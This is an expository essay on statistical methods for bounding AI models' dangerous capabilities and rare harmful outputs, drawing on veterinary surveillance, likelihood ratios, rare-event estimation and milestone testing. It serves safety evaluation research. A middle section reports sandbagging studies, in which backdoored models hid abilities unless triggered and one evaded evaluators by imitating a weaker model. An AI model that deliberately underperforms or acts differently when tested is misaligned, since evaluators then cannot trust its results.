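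Suppose the control succeeds in 9 of 10 runs. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but a procedure with a sensitivity of 61% would do at least this well 5% of the time, so the result shows only that sensitivity exceeds about 61%. With that value, the bound on the rate in use is 1.6%. Because this combines two 95% limits, the company needs a 97.5% limit for each to have 95% confidence in the result, which gives a bound of 2.2%. (If the control succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, the simpler calculation would give 1.2%.)

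The calculation assumes that the control would always succeed under ideal conditions. If it would succeed only 90% of the time, 9 successes in 10 runs would suggest that the test misses nothing.

The choice of control matters more than the number of runs. A very capable model may complete the attack even with badly written prompts, so its success is weak evidence that the same prompts would bring out a weaker model's ability. A control that can only just carry out the attack tests the elicitation more strictly. Several such controls are better still, because ten runs of one model show only how the test works on that model.

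### How veterinary surveys demonstrate freedom from disease

Veterinarians have a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal. Surveyors instead assume that the infection is present at some low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate the chance that the survey would find at least one case:

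surveillance sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)ⁿ.

If this chance is at least 95% and the survey finds nothing, they conclude that the prevalence is below the design value. The company's calculation is the same, but uses a success rate instead of a prevalence. If the model's success rate in use were 1% and the test's sensitivity were 50%, the company's 300 trials would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

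Surveyors also worry about the source of their figure for test sensitivity. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a planned survey for a cattle disease with a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds. The blood test's sensitivity was 83% in experiments but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75% to 80%, so the plan assumes 80%, which requires a sample of 106 herds. If the true sensitivity were 59%, 106 herds would give only 89% confidence, and the survey would need 144 herds to reach the planned confidence. A positive control in an AI test is like the experiments, because testers usually know in advance that the control can do the task and may have tuned their prompts on it.

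The choice of animals also affects the sample size. In an example from *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, another report from the same authority, one group of deer is five times as likely to be infected as the rest. To reach a surveillance sensitivity of 40%, surveyors need 17 samples if 80% of the samples come from the high-risk group, and 50 samples if 10% do. The company could likewise concentrate on the targets where success is most likely, but it would need outside evidence of how much more likely success is on those targets, such as results from a control on the same targets.

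False positives are less of a problem because surveyors investigate every positive until they confirm it or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues say this is why most methods assume the survey produces no false positives. A tester can do the same by reading the transcript of each apparent success. Where follow-up isn't possible, surveyors can allow a few positives. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method for calculating how many positive results are compatible with a prevalence below the design value.

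That allowance depends on knowing the test's false-positive rate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns that surveyors who overestimate this rate will dismiss true cases as errors and may wrongly declare a region free of disease. The company would make the same mistake if, without checking, it dismissed a successful attack as a fluke or a memorised solution.

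Some surveys also report the probability that the country is free of infection, which requires a prior. If there was a 50% chance that the infection was present and the surveillance sensitivity is 95%, a clean survey raises the probability of freedom from 50% to 95%. If there was a 90% chance that it was present, the same survey raises the probability of freedom only from 10% to 69%. Surveyors can update the figure after each period, allowing for the chance that the infection has since arrived from abroad. An AI company would have to make a similar allowance whenever someone retrains the model, gives it new tools or finds a better way to prompt it.

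Testing for a capability differs from surveying for an infection in three ways. Surveyors assume that an infection, if present, would reach at least a chosen minimum, the design prevalence, which is often reasonable because infections spread. A capability has no such minimum, since a model could succeed in half of its attempts with one prompt and in one of a million with another. Surveyors can also list the herds in a country and draw a random sample, but nobody can list all the ways of eliciting a capability. Finally, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas an infected cow doesn't.

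Even with these advantages, veterinary authorities are careful about claiming that a disease is absent. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, on the sheep and goat disease scrapie, notes that EU rules for member states have replaced the term "free" with "negligible risk" for the classical form. The term changed because freedom from the disease is so hard to demonstrate.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

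In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how strongly a test that finds no harmful outputs should count in a model's favour. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. It compares the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and produces harmful outputs at a rate p with the hypothesis that it is safe and produces them at a lower rate rp. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, so a "safe" model produces harmful outputs half as often as an unsafe one.

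If the trials are independent, an unsafe model gives n clean results with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and a safe one with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

After the test, the odds that the model is unsafe equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 has a ratio of 0.77. Even odds then become 0.77 to 1, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

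| Unsafe rate | 520 clean results divide the odds by | Clean results needed to halve the odds | Clean results needed to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

How far a test must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if those odds are at most 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If L is 100 and the odds start even, the test has to divide them by at least 100.

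The approximation also gives a limit on what testing can achieve. Suppose the company can afford at most N trials and wants the likelihood ratio to be no higher than τ. Setting e^(−Np(1 − r)) equal to τ and solving for p gives

lowest informative rate ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If an unsafe model would produce harm less often than that, even 100,000 clean results can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for such harms, testers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. However, counting a more common event can raise the rate above the limit, for example by using a stricter grader that also flags borderline outputs.

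Kaur also claims that above a certain rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For 520 prompts, that rate is about 0.13%. The claim is correct, but a single harmful output can also be evidence of safety. At an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs and a safe one between two and three. Seeing exactly one therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 7, while a clean result divides them by 14. Kaur acknowledges that one confirmed example is still enough to show that the model can produce the output at all.

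### Separation matters more than a high success rate

Most red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) adapt each attempt to the model's last response, so Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The likelihood ratio of n failed campaigns is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. Kaur made up the rates in the table to illustrate the formula.

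| Test | Success against unsafe model | Success against safe model | A clean result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| One campaign | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |

All the campaigns succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model. A campaign that also succeeds 85% of the time against a safe model fails against 10% of unsafe models and 15% of safe ones, so a failure is weak evidence about which kind of model the red team faced. If the two success rates were equal, a failure would be no evidence. One trial of the campaign whose success rates differ widely provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts.

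The formula is simpler for the claim that a capability is absent. A model that lacks the capability never succeeds, so if the grader makes no false alarms, q₀ is zero and the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)ⁿ. The only rate that matters is then q₁, the raw success rate against capable models. Kaur's warning applies mainly to behaviour that acceptable models also sometimes show, such as answering a cleverly disguised harmful request.

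### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the formulas to eight public suites, using each suite's actual number of prompts but assuming the harm rates. The results therefore describe what tests of these sizes could show and don't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things, since one tests whether models refuse harmless requests and another uses multiple-choice questions.

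If a model's harm rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing the harm entirely, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. A harm rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would show no harm 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts.

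Comparing two models takes more data. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites' chances of detecting the difference range from 15% to 59%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur describes the suites as several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms, but how far they fall short depends on the assumed rate. At a rate of 0.001%, the 5% standard requires about 300,000 prompts, 143 times as many as the largest suite has.

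### Testing Kaur's assumptions

The number of trials the company needs depends on the comparison rate. If "safe" means 90% of the unsafe rate instead of half, the company needs five times as many trials. If it means zero, the company needs half as many, so a test that was 100 times too small would still be 50 times too small. The limit of 100,000 trials is more arbitrary, because automated tests may be cheap enough to run many more, and ten times as many trials would lower the boundary tenfold.

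The trials also have to be independent. Kaur acknowledges that prompts from the same template are correlated, but the audit still counts every prompt as a separate trial. The prompts should also resemble real use. In Kaur's comparison with 9,089 real user queries, prompts from two of the suites were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur points out that this comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

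To use the formula for campaigns, testers need the probability that a campaign succeeds when the capability is present (q₁) and when it is absent (q₀), which they rarely know. They can estimate q₁ with a positive control, but 9 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a rate as low as 61%. If q₀ is zero, five failed campaigns reduce the odds that the capability is present by a factor of 100,000 when q₁ is 90%, but by a factor of only about 105 when it is 61%. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for q₀ when it is unknown, which is cautious. Kaur also says that almost no laboratory reports q₁.

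Barrett and colleagues considered reporting likelihood ratios in their review of DeepMind's safety case but decided against it because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was over whether the results carried over to deployment. They instead graded the evidence from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. A likelihood ratio is still useful for planning a test, since it shows how many trials are needed to support the procedure claim even when everything else goes well. For the use claim, an exact number can give a false impression of precision.

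### Weak elicitation

Better prompts, tools or training can bring out abilities that a simple test misses. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing the model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more computing time and repeated attempts. It still describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve, partly because it used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search strategies.

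*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing for dangerous capabilities mathematically. Tests are ordered by the severity of the danger they can detect, and the estimate is the most severe danger found. Because a model in this setup can't pass a test beyond its ability, any error makes the estimate too low. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate of k per unit of severity, the average shortfall is about 1/k, so doubling the detection rate roughly halves the shortfall.

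*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. This is sensible, but a lower bound doesn't show how large the margin should be, because the lower bound on the success rate is still zero after 300 attempts with no successes.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on some tasks unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the evaluators.

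The evaluators used transcripts, prompting and measurements of the models' internal activity, but classified only one model correctly. They were confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but it was one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural.

Training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. However, it sometimes improved the benign models too, which made it hard to tell the two kinds apart, and the evaluators still classified only two of the five models correctly. This confusion matters much less for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because if training raises a benign model's score, the original test understated what the model could do, whatever the reason.

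The demonstrations had to come from the task itself. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't reliably help. A company testing for a rare capability would need at least one successful example, perhaps by a human expert, and might not have one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with built-in triggers may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They give no detection rates because they had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of evaluators. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes fine-tuning on correct answers as a strong way to recover hidden ability from few examples.

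A record without successes is limited evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model may be sandbagging (failing on purpose). Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the capability would recognise the test and deliberately fail every trial. A capable model would then produce a record without successes at least 10% of the time, however many trials the company runs, so the record can lower the odds that the model has the capability by at most a factor of 10. If those odds started even, the probability can't fall below 9%. Kaur makes the more general point that extra trials add little when one decision by the model determines all the results.

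A model may recognise that it is being tested, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this possibility as an open and serious objection to arguments from inability. The paper, which builds on DeepMind's safety case, relies mainly on safeguards and control measures instead, and says there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether.

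### Giving evaluators more access than users

Testers can offset some of these problems by giving themselves advantages that users won't have. They might test a version of the model without refusal training, fine-tune it on similar tasks, or allow it far more computing time. If their elicitation is at least as good as any user's, the test's sensitivity relative to use is at least 100%. The 300 failures then support an upper bound of 1% on the success rate in use, without any correction.

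*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that testers improve a model's performance as much as a motivated bad actor would. It also recommends testing models whose safeguards don't suppress their abilities. But it acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point, because testers can always improve performance a little more. It describes exceeding the bad actor's effort as conservative, but probably too conservative to be a good use of resources.

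OpenAI tried something like this before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anybody can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. This is better evidence of an upper limit than a test of the ordinary model would have been. However, anybody can train the downloaded weights too. OpenAI's advantage was its skill, data and computing power, which a well-funded attacker might match.

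Outside evaluators often have less access than the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, covering the model, information about it and the time for testing. With such levels, readers could compare the access evaluators had with the access users will have.

A company that relies on extra access should check that the access helps. It could give one team the access users will have and another team the extra access, then ask both to elicit the capability from positive controls. If the team with extra access doesn't succeed more often, the company has no measured advantage to rely on. Even a clear advantage might not last. Millions of users can try far more approaches than a small team, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that somebody may discover a better technique after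 release. The company should therefore limit its claim to elicitation no stronger than its own, and test again when stronger methods appear.

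## Estimating rates too small to observe directly

Some rates are too low to measure by counting occurrences. By the rule of three, it takes about three million attempts without a harmful output to show, at 95% confidence, that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below one in a million. Such rates can still matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million rate produces about one harmful output a day if it answers a million queries a day.

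Several methods can estimate or bound these rates from a few hundred or a few thousand trials. Each replaces the missing trials with an assumption, and the result can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Suppose a query makes a model produce a harmful output 0.1% of the time. A single trial will almost certainly record a failure, the same result as for a query that never works. But the 0.1% itself is informative, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set:

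1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the future queries.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score, and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of future queries.

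The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distributions after rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of draws above x is

share above x = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

Here μ sets the distribution's position and β sets its spread. When x is large, ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, so 1 − e^(−ε) is almost exactly ε. The share is then about e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is about (μ − x)/β, a straight line in x.

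Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score, which means that it divides −log p by the same factor. In this made-up example the factor is two:

| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A company that tested 1,000 queries would find that none works more than 0.03% of the time, but would forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries works 13.5% of the time.

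The theorem doesn't show that the Gumbel distribution is the right choice among the three. Jones and colleagues support that choice by an analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its forecasts were. They generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability, even when it is far too small to observe by sampling. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as large.

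The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small that errors of this size hardly matter, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The method underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

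The probability of one exact sentence is only a stand-in for the probability of a useful answer, which a model could word in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

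The same fit can forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query runs once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% probability of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this chance based on 1,000 queries were wrong by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

A company whose model has failed every trial may have nothing to fit. If it estimates elicitation probabilities by sampling, every estimate is zero, and the score of zero is undefined. The tester can avoid this by calculating the probability directly, but only if they can write down the output in advance. They can do that for a sentence, but not for a cyberattack that takes hundreds of actions and could succeed in many ways.

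The fit also can't account for a rare kind of query that is unlike the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a technique that always works. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 future queries have an 86% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The line can then fit those ten points perfectly, but the forecast for the example above is 13.5% whether or not the technique exists.

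Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones, which was true in their experiments by design. Attackers who learn from each refusal would break this assumption.

### Importance sampling of model outputs

Angell and colleagues study a different source of rarity. They keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful output. They describe the earlier framework in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) as varying the query and having the model answer deterministically, to estimate how often it produces a specified output.

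Repeating a query can make a model much more likely to give at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries to five models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

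Some of that increase could come from errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. As with the company's transcripts, testers should read the flagged answers before trusting the count.

Their method avoids most of the sampling by using a second model, called the proposal, which is a modified version of the tested model that produces the behaviour more often:

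1. Draw k outputs from the proposal.
2. Have the judge decide which are harmful.
3. Give each harmful output a weight equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

The weights work like the inverse-probability weights for transcripts. If the proposal makes an output 1,000 times as likely as the tested model does, the output gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

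The best proposal would draw only harmful outputs, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal the rate being estimated, and the estimate would have no chance error. Building this proposal would require already knowing which outputs are harmful and how likely they are. Angell and colleagues try many modified versions of the model on a tenth of the queries and choose the one that seems closest to the best proposal.

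On the 313 queries, 1,000 outputs from the proposal generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 outputs from the tested model. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The advantage was smaller for more common behaviour, such as inventing facts in reply to leading questions.

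This evidence is weakest for the rates where the method would be most useful. If a query's true rate is one in 10,000, 10,000 direct samples will contain no harmful output 37% of the time, and the main comparison leaves out queries with no harmful output in the sample. The remaining direct estimates would average about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for a query on the model Phi-4. No feasible number of direct samples could check that figure.

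The rate for one query also doesn't reliably predict the rate for similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For the query with a rate of 5 in a trillion, the most harmful rewording had an estimated rate of 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the gap, but direct sampling supported the pattern. In a test on a subset of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts for 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst rewordings.

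Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest rate among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original query would have had versions in both groups. Like testing a detector on near-copies of its training cases, this doesn't show that the predictions would hold for new topics.

### A proposal that misses a route

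An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose a model can produce a harmful answer either by complying at once or by refusing at first and then complying later in the same answer. The proposal makes the first route much more likely but the second 90 times less likely.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the tested model | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
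| Weight of each harmful output | 0.00002 | 90 |
| Expected number in 1,000 outputs | 500 | 0.001 |

The true rate is 10 in 100,000. But 99.9% of samples of 1,000 outputs contain nothing from route B, and these give an estimate close to 500 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000, which is only 6% either side of an estimate that is ten times too low.

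The remaining 0.1% of samples usually contain one output from route B. Its weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 9%, 900 times the true rate. These rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the average over all samples is correct, but this doesn't help a company that runs the test only once.

Testers would have trouble telling from the sample that route B is missing. They could check that the weights of all outputs, harmless ones included, average 1 as they should, but leaving out route B would lower the average only to 0.99991, because the route accounts for just 0.009% of the tested model's outputs. Finding 500 harmful outputs in the sample doesn't show that it covers route B either, because all 500 came by the same route.

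As when sampling transcripts, one precaution is to draw a tenth of the outputs from the tested model itself and weight for the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this limits the damage from a rare overestimate, but 99% of samples would still contain nothing from route B. Angell and colleagues blend the two models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the tested model can, but with an equal blend the limit on the weight doubles with every token, from 2 for one token to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. They reduce this problem by using the proposal only for the beginning of an answer and the tested model for the rest.

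Using several proposals that favour different kinds of output gives better protection. If a second proposal took route B often, a mixture of the two would estimate both routes well. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine samples from several versions of a model's output distribution, each tilted by a different amount towards the rare event. They estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. To sample from each tilted version, they repeatedly cut a story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change. This process can also stay on one route for a long time if the stories between two routes are unlikely.

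Even several proposals cover only the routes that somebody has thought of or that the modifications happen to bring out, so an importance-sampling estimate is most reliable as an estimate of the rate by those routes. The method also requires each output's exact probability under both models, and Angell and colleagues' way of building the proposal requires the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it.

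### Proven lower bounds

Even if the total can't be trusted, a tester can still prove a lower bound on the rate. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model gives the probability of every branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that an answer begins with those tokens.

The search repeats these steps until it has used its budget:

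1. Choose the unfinished answer that looks most promising, given its probability and how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful answers.
2. Extend it by each of the most likely next tokens, usually 10 or 20 of them.
3. If the grader labels one of the extended answers harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop extending it.
4. Otherwise, keep the extended answer for a later round.

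Suppose the search finds two harmful beginnings to an answer, neither of which starts with the other, with probabilities of 0.02% and 0.005%. The model's rate of harmful answers to that prompt is then at least 0.025%. This bound has no confidence level because it involves no sampling. It holds even if the search is poor, because missing harmful branches only lowers the bound.

However, the proof concerns answers that the grader labels harmful, and it assumes that nothing later in an answer can undo the label. In several of the experiments, the grader only checked for words on a short list, so an answer that mentioned a listed word in a warning would count towards the bound.

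In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, direct sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for their rate. With the same number of generated tokens, the search proved that the rate was at least about 4 in 10 million. In another experiment, on Phi-4, sampling gave an interval of 0% to 26.4%, while the search proved a rate of at least 2 in 100 trillion. These comparisons favor the search because the budget was only 1,000 tokens, which allowed sampling to produce about 69 complete answers in the first experiment and 12 in the second, judging by the widths of the intervals.

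A proven lower bound can refute a claim that a behaviour is absent or very rare. If a developer says the model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt less than once in 10 million times, a lower bound of 4 in 10 million shows the claim is false. The search also produces the harmful answers, so anyone can inspect them.

But a lower bound cannot support a claim that positive cases are absent. A search that finds nothing gives a bound of zero, which every rate satisfies. A small positive bound doesn't show that the true rate is small either. The bound of 4 in 10 million is compatible with a true rate of 5%, which is more than 100,000 times as high.

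In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound. If the search followed enough answers to the end and found that harmless ones made up 60% of the total probability, the rate of harmful answers could be at most 40%. But any single long answer is very unlikely. Even if each token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 128 tokens has a probability of about one in 700,000, so a thousand such harmless answers would cover only about 0.14% of the total.

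If users sent the Phi-4 prompt a billion times a day, a rate equal to the proven bound would produce one harmful answer in about 120 years. The bound proves that harmful answers are possible, but they may still be rare enough to be acceptable. It also doesn't show that the model has a capability, because a language model normally gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, including correct answers to problems it can't solve. A claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore state the success rate above which the claim would be false.

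### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach is to break one small probability into several larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. The method starts with random prompts and sets a threshold that a fixed share of the answers exceed, such as the longest tenth. It then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeps the changed prompts whose answers still exceed the threshold, and sets a higher threshold for the new sample.

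If a tenth of the answers pass each of three thresholds, and 30% of the final sample reaches the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. A random sample of 400 prompts would contain no answer of that length 89% of the time. The staged method instead estimates the probability from a series of events that each happen at least a tenth of the time. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only a model's answers, not its weights.

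Their estimates depend on the fixed random procedure they use to choose the tokens in each prompt. The results changed substantially when they used a different procedure, and they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use. The method could also miss prompts that give ordinary answers until a small change to the prompt produces an extreme one, because nothing would lead the search towards them.

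Testers can set as many thresholds as they want on the length of an answer. A cyberattack either succeeds or fails, so it has no such natural scale. Testers can create one by dividing the task into milestones, such as finding a weakness, getting access and reaching the protected data.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, used milestones to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks such as setting up their own infrastructure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The testers divide the task into ordered milestones and prepare a starting state for each one, as if the agent had completed everything before it. They run the agent ten times from each state, estimate its chance of passing each milestone, and multiply these chances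 together.

On a task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% Bayesian upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a complete attempt succeeds. If an agent had instead failed 40 complete attempts, the exact bound at 97.5% confidence would have been 8.8%, about 240 times as high.

Part of that difference comes from the prior. Phuong and colleagues used a separate uniform prior for each milestone, which makes passing all of them unlikely even before testing. With one uniform prior for the whole task, the 97.5th percentile of the success rate before testing is 97.5%. With four milestones it is 34%, and with ten it is 0.8%. A tester could therefore get an upper bound below 1% without running any tests, just by dividing the task into ten milestones.

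The product can also be too low, because it assumes that the agent has to pass every milestone in order, with the same chance of passing each as in the test. A real agent might skip a step or find another way to the goal. It might also do better from a state that it reached itself, because it remembers how it got there. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined milestone methods and, according to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, reported that the estimates can understate the rate at which agents complete whole tasks.

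### What a failed attempt erases

Even a correct bound for one complete attempt doesn't show what happens when an agent keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many tries at individual milestones a record of failures at every milestone can cover. They show that the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

Take a record of ten failures at each of four milestones. If the agent's true success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, it would fail all 40 tries 2.5% of the time, so the record can't rule out that rate at 97.5% confidence. The chance of four successes in a row would then be 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. (The rates could differ between milestones, but among all the rates that the record allows, equal ones give the largest product.)

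Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs four successes in a row to finish. In B attempts, such a run can begin at any of the first B − 3, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) ÷ 16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185.

Now suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure wastes only that attempt. It still needs four successes, but they don't have to be consecutive. Ten attempts allow only seven positions for four successes in a row, but 210 ways to choose which four attempts succeed. The chance of finishing is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same record supports a 1% limit for only ten attempts.

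| Attempts | Upper bound on the chance of finishing if a failure erases all progress | Upper bound if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 169 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

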